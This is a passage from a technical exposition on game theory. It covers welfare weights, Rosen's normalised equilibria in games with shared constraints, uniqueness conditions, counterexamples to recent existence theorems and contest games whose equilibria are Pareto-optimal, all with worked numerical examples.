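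The theorem fails if traders exploit their influence on prices. Suppose person 1 offers only 0.1 of a unit of x for sale, while person 2 still takes prices as given and spends a third of their income on x. Then p/3 = 0.1, so p falls to 0.3, and the 0.1 that person 1 earns still buys 1/3 of a unit of y. Person 1 now has 0.9 of x instead of 1/3, and as much y as before. Person 2 has 0.1 of x and 2/3 of y. This is inefficient, because both would gain if person 1 gave up 0.2 of x for 0.1 of y. With only two traders, price-taking is hard to believe, so each "person" in the example makes more sense as a large group of similar people.

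### Choosing the weights

Person 2 has twice the weight of person 1 in the market only because y is worth twice as much as x. If each person owned half of each good instead, the prices would be the same, both incomes would be 1.5, and the weights would be equal. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call this principle "one dollar one vote". Richer people have a lower marginal utility of income, so their utilities need more weight for the market outcome to maximize the weighted sum.

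Argenziano and Gilboa note that climate economists sometimes use Negishi's weights deliberately. With equal weights, the optimal policy in their models would immediately move wealth from rich regions to poor ones, regardless of what happened to the climate. Negishi's weights avoid this by taking the existing inequality as given. This may be convenient for studying climate policy separately from redistribution, but it doesn't show that the weights are fair.

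Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived weighted sums from ethical principles instead. The theorem concerns rankings of lotteries over social outcomes. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, there are three conditions:

- each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory;
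- the overall ranking, of what is better all things considered, obeys them too;
- if lottery A is at least as good as B for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

The overall ranking then follows a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The third condition implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give everyone the same expected utility, so the overall value depends only on the vector of expected utilities. The second condition implies that the overall value of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their values. The set of expected-utility vectors is convex, and the only functions on it with this averaging property are weighted sums plus a constant. The last part of the third condition lets us choose positive weights.

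In the converse theorem, the weights can differ from one Pareto optimum to another, and each set is used only to identify that one point. Harsanyi's theorem gives a single set of weights that ranks all outcomes, including those that are not Pareto-optimal.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and requiring them to be equal doesn't determine the division, because each person's utility can be rescaled. For example, √s and 2√s represent the same preferences over lotteries for person 1, but equal weights divide the unit equally if we use √s and give person 1 a share of 4/5 if we use 2√s. Choosing the weights means deciding how much a gain for one person counts against a loss for the other. Harsanyi held that this decision can have an objective basis or rest on value judgements, depending on how much we know about the people involved.

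Many economists object that no amount of knowledge would help. They hold that a utility function only describes one person's choices, and that choices give us no way to compare one person's utility with another's. If so, any set of weights is arbitrary, and economists can identify the Pareto optima but have no basis for choosing among them.

Argenziano and Gilboa reply that real choices contain more information than this, because people cannot perceive very small differences. Someone may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, however much sugar is already in it, yet still clearly prefer some amounts of sugar to others. A person's just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in utility they notice, and the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that these differences should count equally for everyone. Each person's weight is then 1 divided by their just-noticeable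 difference. If person 1 notices changes of 0.05 in √s, and person 2 notices changes of 0.1 in √(1 − s), the weights are 20 and 10, and person 1 gets 4/5 of the unit. Doubling person 1's utility numbers would also double their just-noticeable difference and halve their weight, so the division would stay the same.

They also derive these weights from a condition on society's preferences. When a choice affects only one person, society should prefer one option to another exactly when that person does, and should be no more sensitive to the difference than that person is. Together with some technical assumptions, this condition gives Edgeworth's weights for any set of allocations in which each person's utilities differ by whole numbers of noticeable steps.

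With this reply, comparisons have a meaning, since psychologists can measure what people notice. Whether people who notice more should get more is a separate question, and Argenziano and Gilboa raise a difficult case. A connoisseur and a novice are to divide an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur perceives many differences between the bottles and the novice perceives few, so Edgeworth's weights give the connoisseur the better bottle. But the connoisseur probably learned to recognize good wine by drinking plenty of it. Argenziano and Gilboa agree that this division seems unfair. They suggest a model with several periods, in which giving the novice the better bottle could be worthwhile because the novice would learn to appreciate it, but they leave that model to future research.

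## A capacity limit shared by all players

Two people share an internet connection with a capacity of 1. User 1 takes x₁, user 2 takes x₂, and each values the amount they get at its square root. Under the shared constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, user 1 can choose any amount from 0 to 1 − x₂, and user 2 any amount from 0 to 1 − x₁. This is a generalised game in Debreu's sense, because each user's options depend on what the other does.

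Each user always gains from more capacity, so their best reply is to take everything the other leaves. Every division that uses all the capacity is therefore an equilibrium, even a very unequal one such as (0.99, 0.01), where user 2 would like more but only user 1 can release it. No other profile is an equilibrium, because either user would gain by taking the capacity left over.

The payoffs are the same as in the division problem with square-root utilities, where every division that wastes nothing is Pareto-optimal. So this game has infinitely many equilibria, all of them Pareto-optimal.

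### Rosen's existence theorem

Rosen studied games of this kind in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). The strategy profile must lie in a non-empty, convex, compact set S, which in the capacity game is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each player's payoff is continuous in the whole profile and concave in that player's own strategy. Rosen proved that such a game has an equilibrium, meaning a profile in S from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy while keeping the profile in S.

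The proof used for the duopoly does not carry over directly. If both users reply separately to (0, 0), each takes 1, and (1, 1) is outside S. Rosen's proof avoids this by choosing all the replies together. For each profile x, find the profile y in S that maximises

Σ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ),

where each term is what player i would get by switching alone to their part of y. The sum is continuous, and it is concave in y, so its maximisers form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile x* that is a maximiser when x = x*. This x* is an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by a permitted change of their own, that change would also raise the sum. In the capacity game the sum is √y₁ + √y₂ whatever x is, so this method finds (1/2, 1/2).

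In *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, Calderón and Cotrina (2023) show that the theorem also follows from Arrow and Debreu's existence theorem.

Multiplying each player's payoff by a positive weight rᵢ changes nobody's preferences, so the equilibria stay the same. But it changes the sum, so the method may find a different equilibrium. Rosen used such weights to distinguish between equilibria.

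### Prices and weights

The price of a constraint for a player, also known as its Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which that player's payoff would rise if the limit were relaxed for them alone. At a full division of the capacity, user i's price is

λᵢ = 1/(2√xᵢ).

At (0.36, 0.64), for example, the prices are about 0.83 and 0.625. An equilibrium is normalised for the weights r₁, …, rₙ if there is a common price λ such that every player's own price is λ/rᵢ. The division (0.36, 0.64) is normalised for the weights 0.6 and 0.8, with a common price of 0.5. A larger weight means a lower price, and so a larger share:

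xᵢ = rᵢ² / (r₁² + r₂²).

The same formula gave the division that maximises a weighted sum of square-root utilities. At a normalised equilibrium, rᵢ times user i's marginal payoff is the same for both users. The maximum of a weighted sum of payoffs satisfies the same condition with the welfare weight wᵢ in place of rᵢ, so Rosen's weights are welfare weights in this game. The same argument works whenever each player's payoff is concave and depends only on their own strategy. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) state the result for equal weights in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*.

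The two extreme divisions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equilibria, but they are not normalised equilibria for any positive weights, because the Lagrange multiplier on the capacity limit is infinite for the user who gets nothing. They are also the two Pareto optima that need a welfare weight of zero.

With a single shared constraint, any equilibrium where every player's multiplier λᵢ is positive and finite is normalised for the weights rᵢ = 1/λᵢ. An equilibrium with several shared constraints may not be normalised for any weights, because the same weights must match the players' multipliers on every constraint.

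Normalised equilibria are useful when a rule forbids an outcome without specifying who must prevent it. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) gives the example of two robots that must avoid each other, either of which could yield. Its method assigns each robot a share of the responsibility, which fixes the ratio of their Lagrange multipliers on the shared constraint and so selects an equilibrium. Changing the shares can change total welfare even when the limit stays the same.

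Equal weights give everyone the same price, and engineers often defend this choice as fair. Hall and colleagues object that equal prices mean little unless the players' payoffs are in comparable units. For example, tripling user 1's payoff does not change the set of equilibria in the capacity game, but the equilibrium with equal prices moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (0.9, 0.1). They suggest choosing a fairness criterion first and then finding the equilibrium that scores highest on it. One such criterion, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the players' gains over a fallback outcome. If neither user gets any capacity in the fallback, the product is largest at (1/2, 1/2), and tripling user 1's payoff does not change this.

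### When each user also harms the other

Now suppose that each user also loses the amount the other takes, perhaps because heavy use slows the connection:

u₁ = √x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = √x₂ − x₁.

The new terms do not depend on the user's own choice, so the equilibria, their prices and their Rosen weights are the same as before. But at the equal division (1/2, 1/2), each user now gets √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.207. If each took only 1/4, both would get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the equal division is no longer even weakly Pareto-optimal.

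With equal welfare weights, the total payoff is highest at (1/4, 1/4), which leaves half the capacity unused. With equal Rosen weights, the normalised equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). The two kinds of weight have parted because the welfare calculation includes the harm to the other user and the equilibrium condition does not. When the limit applies to the players' total, the conditions for every player i are

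rᵢ ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = λ at a normalised equilibrium, and
wᵢ ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σ wⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ = μ at a social optimum that reaches the limit,

where the sum runs over the other players and μ is the limit's price in terms of welfare, which cannot be negative. If there are no externalities, the sum is zero and the two kinds of weight coincide. They also coincide if the sum is the same for every player, provided that μ is not negative and that the payoffs are jointly concave, so that the condition guarantees a maximum.

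This can happen if the harm is halved, so that each user loses only half of what the other takes. With equal weights, the sum is then −1/2 for both users. At (1/2, 1/2) this gives μ = 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207, so the equal division maximises the total payoff despite the externality. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the normalised equilibrium is still (0.36, 0.64), but the left-hand side of the welfare condition there is 0.1 for user 1 and 0.2 for user 2, so moving some capacity to user 2 would raise the weighted sum. With the full harm and equal weights, μ would be 0.707 − 1, which is negative, so both users should take less.

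Some equilibria are Pareto-optimal even with the full harm. If the users cut their shares by small amounts a and b, user 1 gains when b is more than a/(2√x₁), and user 2 gains when a is more than b/(2√x₂). Both users can gain only if x₁x₂ is greater than 1/16, which means that both shares are above about 0.067. More unequal divisions are Pareto-optimal, but the Rosen weights and welfare weights can still differ there. At (0.96, 0.04), the Rosen weights are in a ratio of about 4.9 to 1, while the welfare weights that select the same division are in a ratio of about 2.3 to 1.

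### Enforcing a limit

A regulator can use the prices to choose an equilibrium. Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth, tightness of a common environmental constraint …*, describe charging player i a penalty of λ/rᵢ for each unit by which the players' total exceeds the limit. In the capacity game with equal weights, each user would pay about 0.71 per unit of excess. Each user can then choose any amount, and the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), where nobody pays. At (0.6, 0.4), user 2's marginal payoff is about 0.79, which is more than the penalty, so user 2 would gain by exceeding the limit and paying.

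The penalty enforces the limit, but the limit may be too loose. When each user loses the full amount the other takes, the regulator could lower the limit to 1/2 and charge each user 1 per unit of excess. The only equilibrium would then be (1/4, 1/4), which has the highest total payoff. Krawczyk and Tidball (2009), in *How to use Rosen's normalised equilibrium to enforce a socially desirable Pareto efficient solution*, examine when a regulator can make the equilibrium match a Pareto-efficient solution. They point out that such a solution is generically not an equilibrium, so the regulator has to create incentives for it.

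Boucekkine and colleagues apply the idea to Flanders and Wallonia, two Belgian regions under a common emission limit. Around 2000, Flanders used 61 per cent of Belgium's energy and produced 57 per cent of its value added, while Wallonia used 33 per cent and produced 24 per cent. In the simplest version of their model, a region's revenue depends only on its own energy use, so the equilibrium with equal weights is also the efficient solution with equal weights. In a second version, each region's output also benefits from activity in the other, so this argument no longer applies. Raising Flanders' weight reduces its responsibility for meeting the limit, and the regulator can compare the equilibria that different weights produce. Boucekkine and colleagues prefer this to imposing a Pareto-efficient solution, which they consider politically unrealistic for two regions with different ethnic identities.

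**Charging two cars.** Hall and colleagues give numbers for two electric cars that share a charging capacity of 1. Each car has a cost that grows with the square of the shortfall in its battery, and it pays a price for electricity that rises with total demand. The cost

5(1 − xᵢ)² + xᵢ(x₁ + x₂)

reproduces their results. The equilibria are the full divisions from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182). A car with more than 0.818 would rather charge less, because the electricity costs more than the extra charge is worth.

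With equal weights, the normalised equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), which also has the lowest total cost because each car harms the other equally by raising its electricity price. Hall and colleagues then multiply the first car's cost by 3, as if it had a more urgent need to charge. This has the same effect as giving it three times the Rosen weight. The normalised equilibrium moves to about (0.659, 0.341) and no longer matches the division with the lowest weighted total cost, which is (0.7, 0.3) when the first car's cost is counted three times.

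### When the equilibrium is unique

Rosen's uniqueness theorem uses a condition called diagonal strict concavity. Suppose that each player chooses one number, and for given positive weights write

g(x) = (r₁ ∂u₁/∂x₁, …, rₙ ∂uₙ/∂xₙ).

This list shows how strongly each player wants to raise their own number, multiplied by their weight. A game is diagonally strictly concave for these weights if every two different profiles x and y in S satisfy

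(y − x)·g(x) + (x − y)·g(y) > 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With one player, this is ordinary strict concavity.

Suppose x and y are two different normalised equilibria for the same weights r. Since x is a normalised equilibrium and y is in S, (y − x)·g(x) ≤ 0. Likewise, (x − y)·g(y) ≤ 0. The two terms therefore add up to zero or less, which contradicts the condition. So there is at most one normalised equilibrium for each set of weights that satisfies the condition.

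In a game without shared constraints, every equilibrium satisfies the first inequality for all positive weights, because each player's term is zero or less. Diagonal strict concavity for a single set of weights therefore proves that the game has only one equilibrium. With a shared constraint, each term may not be zero or less, because moving from one full division to another requires both users to change their shares at once. In the capacity game, each user's marginal payoff falls as their share grows, so diagonal strict concavity holds for all positive weights wherever both shares are positive. The game therefore has one normalised equilibrium for each ratio of weights, but infinitely many equilibria in total.

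For smooth payoffs there is a simple test. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of g, with one row for each entry of g and one column for each player's number. The condition holds if G plus its transpose (G with rows and columns exchanged) is negative definite throughout S. A symmetric two-by-two matrix is negative definite if its top-left entry is negative and its determinant is positive. In the duopoly with equal weights,

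g(q) = (12 − 2q₁ − q₂, 12 − q₁ − 2q₂),

so the rows of G are (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The rows of the sum are (−4, −2) and (−2, −4), and its determinant is 16 − 4 = 12. The equilibrium at (4, 4) is therefore the only one.

The copying game, with payoffs −xᵢ² + 2x₁x₂, fails the test because the determinant for weights r₁ and r₂ is −4(r₁ − r₂)², which is never positive. No choice of weights could work, because every profile (α, α) is an equilibrium.

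Some games pass the test only with the right weights. Suppose that, with equal weights, G has rows (−2, 4) and (1/2, −2), so player 1 responds much more strongly to player 2 than player 2 does to player 1. The determinant of the sum is 16 − 4.5², which is negative, so the game fails. With weights of 1 and 8, the rows of the sum are (−4, 8) and (8, −32), and the determinant is 64, so the game passes.

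Rosen also proposed a model of how players might reach the equilibrium. Each player continuously adjusts their strategy in the direction that raises their own payoff, at a speed proportional to their weight, with the players keeping their joint strategy in S. If the matrix test holds throughout S, they converge to the normalised equilibrium for those weights.

Uniqueness has no bearing on efficiency, because adding the harm between the two users leaves g unchanged.

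### Constraints that are not convex

Rosen's theorem requires a convex set S. Debreu's allows other shapes, but assumes that each player has a permitted strategy whatever the others do. In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Philip Jordan and Maryam Kamgarpour consider a constraint that satisfies neither requirement. Two players choose numbers from 0 to 1, and the product (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) must lie between two small positive bounds. The numbers are therefore either both above 1/2 or both below it, so S has two separate pieces. If one player chooses exactly 1/2, the other has no permitted strategy.

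For a fixed x₂, however, the permitted values of x₁ form an interval. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore assume only that each shared constraint requires a function to be at least some threshold, and that this function is concave in each player's own strategy. They also assume that at every permitted profile, each player can move away from all the binding constraints. This excludes the constraint (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≥ 0, whose permitted profiles form two squares that touch at a corner. When x₂ is 1/2, player 1 can choose any number, but if x₂ rises slightly, every number below 1/2 becomes unavailable.

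Their theorem states that a game with such constraints has an equilibrium if some profile is permitted and each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. This is true for two players who each choose one number, but false in general. In one counterexample, two players each choose an arrow of length at most 1 in the plane, starting from the same point. The dot product of the two arrows must be at least 1/2, so they are never more than 60 degrees apart. Each player's payoff is the dot product of their own arrow with the other's arrow rotated 30 degrees anticlockwise.

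The payoffs and the constraint are linear in each player's own arrow, and all the assumptions of the theorem hold. A best reply always has length 1, and the best reply to an arrow of length 1 points 30 degrees ahead of it. No equilibrium exists, because each arrow would have to be 30 degrees ahead of the other, which is impossible.

The mistake is in a lemma about the shape of S. The proof claims that each connected piece of S can shrink continuously to a point within S. But here the two arrows can turn together through a full circle, so S has a hole, like a ring. The fixed-point theorem used in the proof does not apply to such shapes, and a ring can rotate so that every point moves.

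Jordan and Kamgarpour also explain why they require the constraints to be shared. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose numbers x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1, and each wants their own number to be as small as possible. Player 1's constraint is that x₂ must be at least 1/2, and player 2's is that x₁ must be at least 1/2. Both constraints hold only if both numbers are at least 1/2. But each player could then gain by choosing 0, which breaks only the other player's constraint, so there is no equilibrium. If both players had to respect both constraints, (1/2, 1/2) would be an equilibrium.

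**An algorithm for potential games.** The second part of the paper gives a method for finding approximate equilibria in games that have a potential. Such a game has an equilibrium wherever the potential is highest in S, so the method does not depend on the faulty theorem. Each player adds a small multiple η of the logarithm of the remaining slack to their payoff and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that increases this sum. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, which keeps the players inside S if their steps are suitably small. Each player needs to know only how their own strategy affects their payoff and the constraints.

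Under further smoothness assumptions, the players at some point reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by deviating, within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. For similar games without shared constraints, the bound grows with 1/ε². The players must start from a profile that meets every constraint with some slack, and finding one can be NP-hard.

In the capacity game, the logarithm lowers both users' marginal payoffs by the same amount, η divided by the unused capacity. With these adjusted payoffs, the users are in equilibrium only when their shares are equal, and those shares approach 1/2 as η shrinks. A method for finding an equilibrium can therefore also determine which one is found, in this case the normalised equilibrium with equal weights.

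### Strategies that are functions

In some applications, a strategy is a function rather than a short list of numbers. For example, a gas supplier has to decide how much gas to feed into a pipeline at every moment. *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Bongarti and Hintermüller, 2025) studies such games in Banach spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions.

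Existence proofs for generalised games usually assume lower semicontinuity, which means that a small change in the other players' strategies never makes a player's options disappear abruptly. This is hard to verify when the constraints come from the equations of gas flow. Bongarti and Hintermüller instead use the set of all pairs of strategy profiles (x, y) in which each player's part of y is permitted when the others play x. In their first theorem, they prove that the game has an equilibrium if this set is convex, some profile is permitted when everyone plays it, the strategy sets are compact and the costs are suitable.

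The example with separate constraints from the previous pages refutes this theorem too. Its permitted pairs form a convex set, since they are those where both numbers in x are at least 1/2 and both numbers in y are between 0 and 1. The theorem's other assumptions also hold. The proof assumes that if a profile is not an equilibrium, there is a better reply that satisfies every player's constraint. In the example, each player's profitable move to 0 breaks the other's constraint. With a shared convex constraint, this step is valid because a permitted change by one player always leads to another profile in S. In that case, the theorem extends Rosen's existence result to infinitely many dimensions.

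Bongarti and Hintermüller also extend the uniqueness theorem. Under a shared convex constraint, each set of weights that satisfies the counterpart of Rosen's condition has exactly one normalised equilibrium. They describe the weights as a bias in the players' prices. Raising one player's weight moves that player's strategy in a direction that lowers their own cost, just as a larger weight brings a user more capacity.

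### Equilibria as Pareto optima of another problem

*Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (Feinstein and Rudloff, 2021) proves that the equilibria of any game with a shared constraint are exactly the Pareto optima of a certain problem with several objectives. The theorem requires no concavity or convexity. But the objectives are not just the players' payoffs, so the theorem does not show that the equilibria are Pareto-optimal for the players.

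Feinstein, Hey and Rudloff (2024), in *Approximating the set of Nash equilibria for convex games*, give a simpler version with a separate problem for each player. In a game with two players who each choose a number, player 1's problem is to minimise three quantities:

x₂, −x₂ and −u₁(x).

Any change in x₂ lowers either x₂ or −x₂, so one profile can dominate another in this problem only if x₂ is the same in both. The only possible improvement is to raise player 1's payoff by changing x₁, so a profile is Pareto-optimal exactly when player 1 is using a best reply. Player 2's problem works the same way, and the equilibria are the profiles that are Pareto-optimal in both problems.

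In the capacity game with harm, (1/2, 1/2) is Pareto-optimal in both constructed problems, even though (1/4, 1/4) gives both users more. The profile (1/4, 1/4) does not dominate (1/2, 1/2) in either problem because the other user's share is different. In user 1's problem, (1/4, 1/4) is not Pareto-optimal, because (3/4, 1/4) keeps x₂ the same and raises user 1's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.62.

The original version combines these comparisons into a single problem. One profile counts as at least as good as another if some player's payoff is at least as high and all the other players' strategies are the same. Unlike an ordinary Pareto comparison, this one is not transitive. Profile A can be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, while A and C cannot be compared because they differ in every player's strategy.

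The construction is meant to find all the equilibria of a game, since most methods find only one. If the payoffs and constraints are linear, existing algorithms for problems with several objectives can find the whole set exactly. Feinstein and colleagues extend the approach to games in which each player's cost is convex in the whole strategy profile (equivalently, each payoff is jointly concave). The constraints must be either a shared set with flat faces or a separate convex set for each player. Their algorithm produces a set of profiles that contains every equilibrium, and no player can gain more than a chosen ε by deviating from any profile in the set.

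## Effort split between a common contest and private work: an equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal

An equilibrium can be Pareto-optimal even when players harm each other and nobody is at the edge of their strategy set. Gorelik and Zolotova (2022), in *A class of game models with equilibrium, stable and pareto-optimal solutions*, describe games with this property in which each player divides a resource between a contest with the other players and a private activity. A player's contest result depends on everybody's choices, while the private result depends only on the player's own, and the payoff is the smaller of the two results. A firm might be in this position if it needs both customers and goods to sell them, so that a surplus of either is useless.

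In a simple example, two players each have one unit of effort. Player i puts xᵢ into the contest and the rest into private work, and the payoff is

uᵢ = min(xᵢ − xⱼ/2 + 1/4, 1 − xᵢ),

where j is the other player. More contest effort raises a player's contest result and lowers the private one, so the best reply makes them equal. This gives xᵢ = 3/8 + xⱼ/4, and the only profile where both players use their best reply is (1/2, 1/2). Each player then gets 1/2.

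To see that this equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, suppose that some profile (y₁, y₂) gives both players at least 1/2. Their contest results must then satisfy

y₁ − y₂/2 + 1/4 ≥ 1/2 and y₂ − y₁/2 + 1/4 ≥ 1/2.

Adding these inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1. But the private results are at least 1/2 only if y₁ and y₂ are both at most 1/2. So y₁ = y₂ = 1/2, which is the equilibrium.

The equilibrium also maximises the equally weighted sum of payoffs. If total contest effort is S, the total payoff cannot exceed either the sum of the contest results, 1/2 + S/2, or the sum of the private results, 2 − S. Both sums equal 1 at S = 1, and at any other S one of them is below 1. The total payoff is therefore at most 1, which is the total at the equilibrium.

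The minimum of two linear functions is concave, so both payoffs are jointly concave. Joint concavity alone cannot explain why this equilibrium is efficient, because the payoffs in Rogawski's game are also jointly concave and its equilibrium is inefficient.

### What the kink does

Each player's payoff rises with slope 1 in their own effort up to the best reply and then falls with slope −1, so its graph has a kink at the top. In the duopoly, profit is flat at the top, so a firm that cuts its output slightly loses almost nothing and helps its rival. Here, a player who alone cuts contest effort by ε loses ε. If both cut by ε, each contest result falls by ε because of the player's own cut and rises by only ε/2 because of the other's, so both players lose ε/2.

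The first-order test from the duopoly section needs derivatives, which do not exist at a kink, but there is a substitute. The smaller of two numbers is never more than any weighted average of them. Giving the contest result a weight of 2/3 and the private result a weight of 1/3 yields

u₁ ≤ 1/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/3 and u₂ ≤ 1/2 + (x₂ − x₁)/3.

Player 1's effort has a slope of 1/3 in the bound on u₁ and −1/3 in the bound on u₂, so the two cancel when we add the bounds. In a smooth game, a player's own slope at an interior equilibrium must be zero, so it cannot cancel the externality. At the kink, we can choose any own slope between −1 and 1, including 1/3.

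Other averages show that the equilibrium maximises λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ whenever λ₁/λ₂ is between 2/7 and 7/2. In the division problem, each point on the quarter circle maximised the weighted sum for only one ratio. Because the equilibrium here works for a range of ratios, it stays Pareto-optimal after small changes to the numbers in the formulas for the contest and private results. Dubey's theorem does not apply, because it assumes twice-differentiable payoffs.

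Rounding off the kink makes the equilibrium inefficient again. Write A for a player's contest result and B for the private result, and replace min(A, B) with

−(1/k) ln(e^(−kA) + e^(−kB)),

which is smooth and approaches the minimum as k grows. Each player's best reply still makes A and B equal, so the equilibrium is still (1/2, 1/2). But each player's own slope there is now 0, and the externality on the other is −1/4. For k = 10, each player gets about 0.431 at the equilibrium and would get about 0.436 if both reduced their contest effort to 0.454. The gain they miss is about 0.057/k, so it disappears as the corner sharpens. Exact Pareto optimality depends on the kink, but an equilibrium with a slightly rounded corner is nearly efficient.

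### Strong equilibrium and larger groups

Robert Aumann introduced the strong equilibrium in 1959. In symbols, x* is a strong equilibrium if no group S has a joint strategy y_S for which

uᵢ(y_S, x*₋S) > uᵢ(x*) for every member i of S,

where x*₋S means that everybody outside the group keeps to x*. A group of one gives the Nash condition, and a group of all the players gives weak Pareto optimality.

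*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* notes that critics find strong Nash equilibrium too demanding, because it allows players unlimited private communication and many games have no such equilibrium. Dubey uses an even stricter version, also called super strong equilibrium, in which no group can help one member without hurting another. The equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2) also meets this condition, because each player has only one best reply and no other profile gives both players at least 1/2.

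Gorelik and Zolotova prove that, under "natural assumptions of the monotonicity of the criteria", a Nash equilibrium exists in their class of games, with any number of players, and is strong, stable and Pareto-optimal. Monotonicity makes existence easy to prove. If the contest result rises with a player's own effort and the private result falls, the player's payoff rises until the two results are equal and then falls. The payoff is therefore quasi-concave in the player's own effort, and if the payoffs are also continuous, the theorem on pure equilibria applies.

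The equilibrium is strong if no group can gain by cutting its members' contest effort together. At an equilibrium where each player's contest result equals their private result, anyone who gains must have a better private result, and so must have cut their contest effort. If every member of a group gains, they must therefore all have cut their contest effort, and all their contest results must have risen.

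With four players, the equilibrium can fail to be Pareto-optimal. Suppose player i's contest result is xᵢ minus half the total effort of the other three, plus 3/4. It still rises with the player's own effort and falls with the others'. The equilibrium effort is again 1/2, and each player gets 1/2. But if all four reduce their effort to 1/4, each contest result is 1/4 − 3/8 + 3/4 = 5/8 and each private result is 3/4, so everyone gets 5/8. A unit of effort raises a player's own contest result by 1 and lowers the other three players' results by 3/2 in total. For the theorem to hold, "monotonicity" has to rule out such cases, so it must restrict joint changes of effort as well as changes by one player.

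In a contest for a fixed prize, a group cannot make every member better off by cutting its effort, because the outsiders' shares do not fall and so the group's total share cannot rise. Suppose that two players divide a prize of 1 in proportion to their contest efforts xᵢ, and each player's payoff is the smaller of their share and 1 − xᵢ, the effort left for private work. The equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), with a payoff of 1/2 each. If both cut their contest effort to 1/4, they do more private work, but their payoffs stay at 1/2 because each still gets half the prize and the share is now the smaller number.

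If the payoff were instead the sum of the share and the private result, private work would always be valuable. In equilibrium, each player would put 1/4 into the contest and get 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25. If both put in only 1/8, they would still split the prize equally and would each get 1.375. The contest is wasteful here because private output benefits a player even without a larger share of the prize.

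The result also requires that players harm each other only through the contest. If we subtract xⱼ from player i's payoff in the original example, the equilibrium is still (1/2, 1/2), but both players now get 0. If neither put any effort into the contest, each would get 1/4.

**Moving first.** Gorelik and Zolotova also consider a two-player version where one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other replies. Economists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. They show that both players then do at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium. If the Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, neither can do strictly better, so commitment leaves both payoffs unchanged. In the example, the leader expects the reply 3/8 + x₁/4 and gets

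min(7x₁/8 + 1/16, 1 − x₁),

which is highest at x₁ = 1/2. In the duopoly, by contrast, a firm that commits first makes 6, its rival makes 3, and their profits are 18 and 9 instead of 16 each. The leader gains by pushing the follower back.

Gorelik and Zolotova (2024), in *About one differential game with payment functions type of Germeier's convolution*, extend the model to a differential game, in which players divide their resources continuously over time. Under similar monotonicity assumptions, Nash and Stackelberg equilibria exist, coincide and are Pareto-optimal. Case (1974) had studied games with Pareto-optimal equilibria in *A class of games having Pareto optimal Nash equilibria*. Surveys of differential games and potential games cite that paper.

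### A condition on every group at once

Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, look for general conditions under which a strong equilibrium exists. Their theorem, published in a journal in 2014, assumes convex, compact strategy sets, continuous and concave payoffs, and a property called coalition consistency.

Fix a set of non-negative weights for the members of each possible group S, not all zero. If the outsiders keep to a profile x, a best joint reply for the group is a choice z_S that maximises

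Σ wᵢˢ uᵢ(z_S, x₋S),

where the sum runs over the members of S and wᵢˢ is member i's weight in that group. A game is coalition consistent if there are weights for which every profile x has some profile z that contains a best joint reply for every group. The same z must suit each player alone, each pair, each larger group and all the players together.

The proof resembles the one for Nash equilibrium. It maps each profile x to the set of profiles z in which every group's joint strategy maximizes a weighted sum of its members' payoffs, given what the others play in x. Coalition consistency ensures that this set is not empty, concavity in the group's joint strategy makes it convex, and continuity gives the map a closed graph. By Kakutani's theorem, some profile then belongs to its own set. No group can make all its members better off there, because that would raise its weighted sum above the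 maximum.

Two neighbours who look after a wall between their gardens illustrate the condition. Each spends an amount xᵢ on the side facing the other, so that the other gets the benefit, and the payoffs are

u₁ = x₂ − x₁² and u₂ = x₁ − x₂².

The law requires each neighbour to spend at least 1/2, and neither can spend more than 2. Each neighbour's best reply is always 1/2, and the total payoff, x₁ − x₁² + x₂ − x₂², is also highest when both spend 1/2. So z = (1/2, 1/2) suits everybody, whatever x is, and it is a strong equilibrium with a payoff of 1/4 each. If the legal minimum were 1/4, both neighbours would spend 1/4 and get 3/16, although both would prefer that they each spend 1/2. Coalition consistency would then fail, because (1/4, 1/4) is not the best joint choice for any weights.

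The prisoner's dilemma fails for the same reason. Defecting is each player's only best reply to any strategy, so z would have to be mutual defection, but mutual defection doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the payoffs. A version with jointly concave payoffs fails too. If xᵢ is player i's level of cooperation from 0 to 1, and the payoffs are −x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂, each player's best reply is always 0, but both would gain by moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

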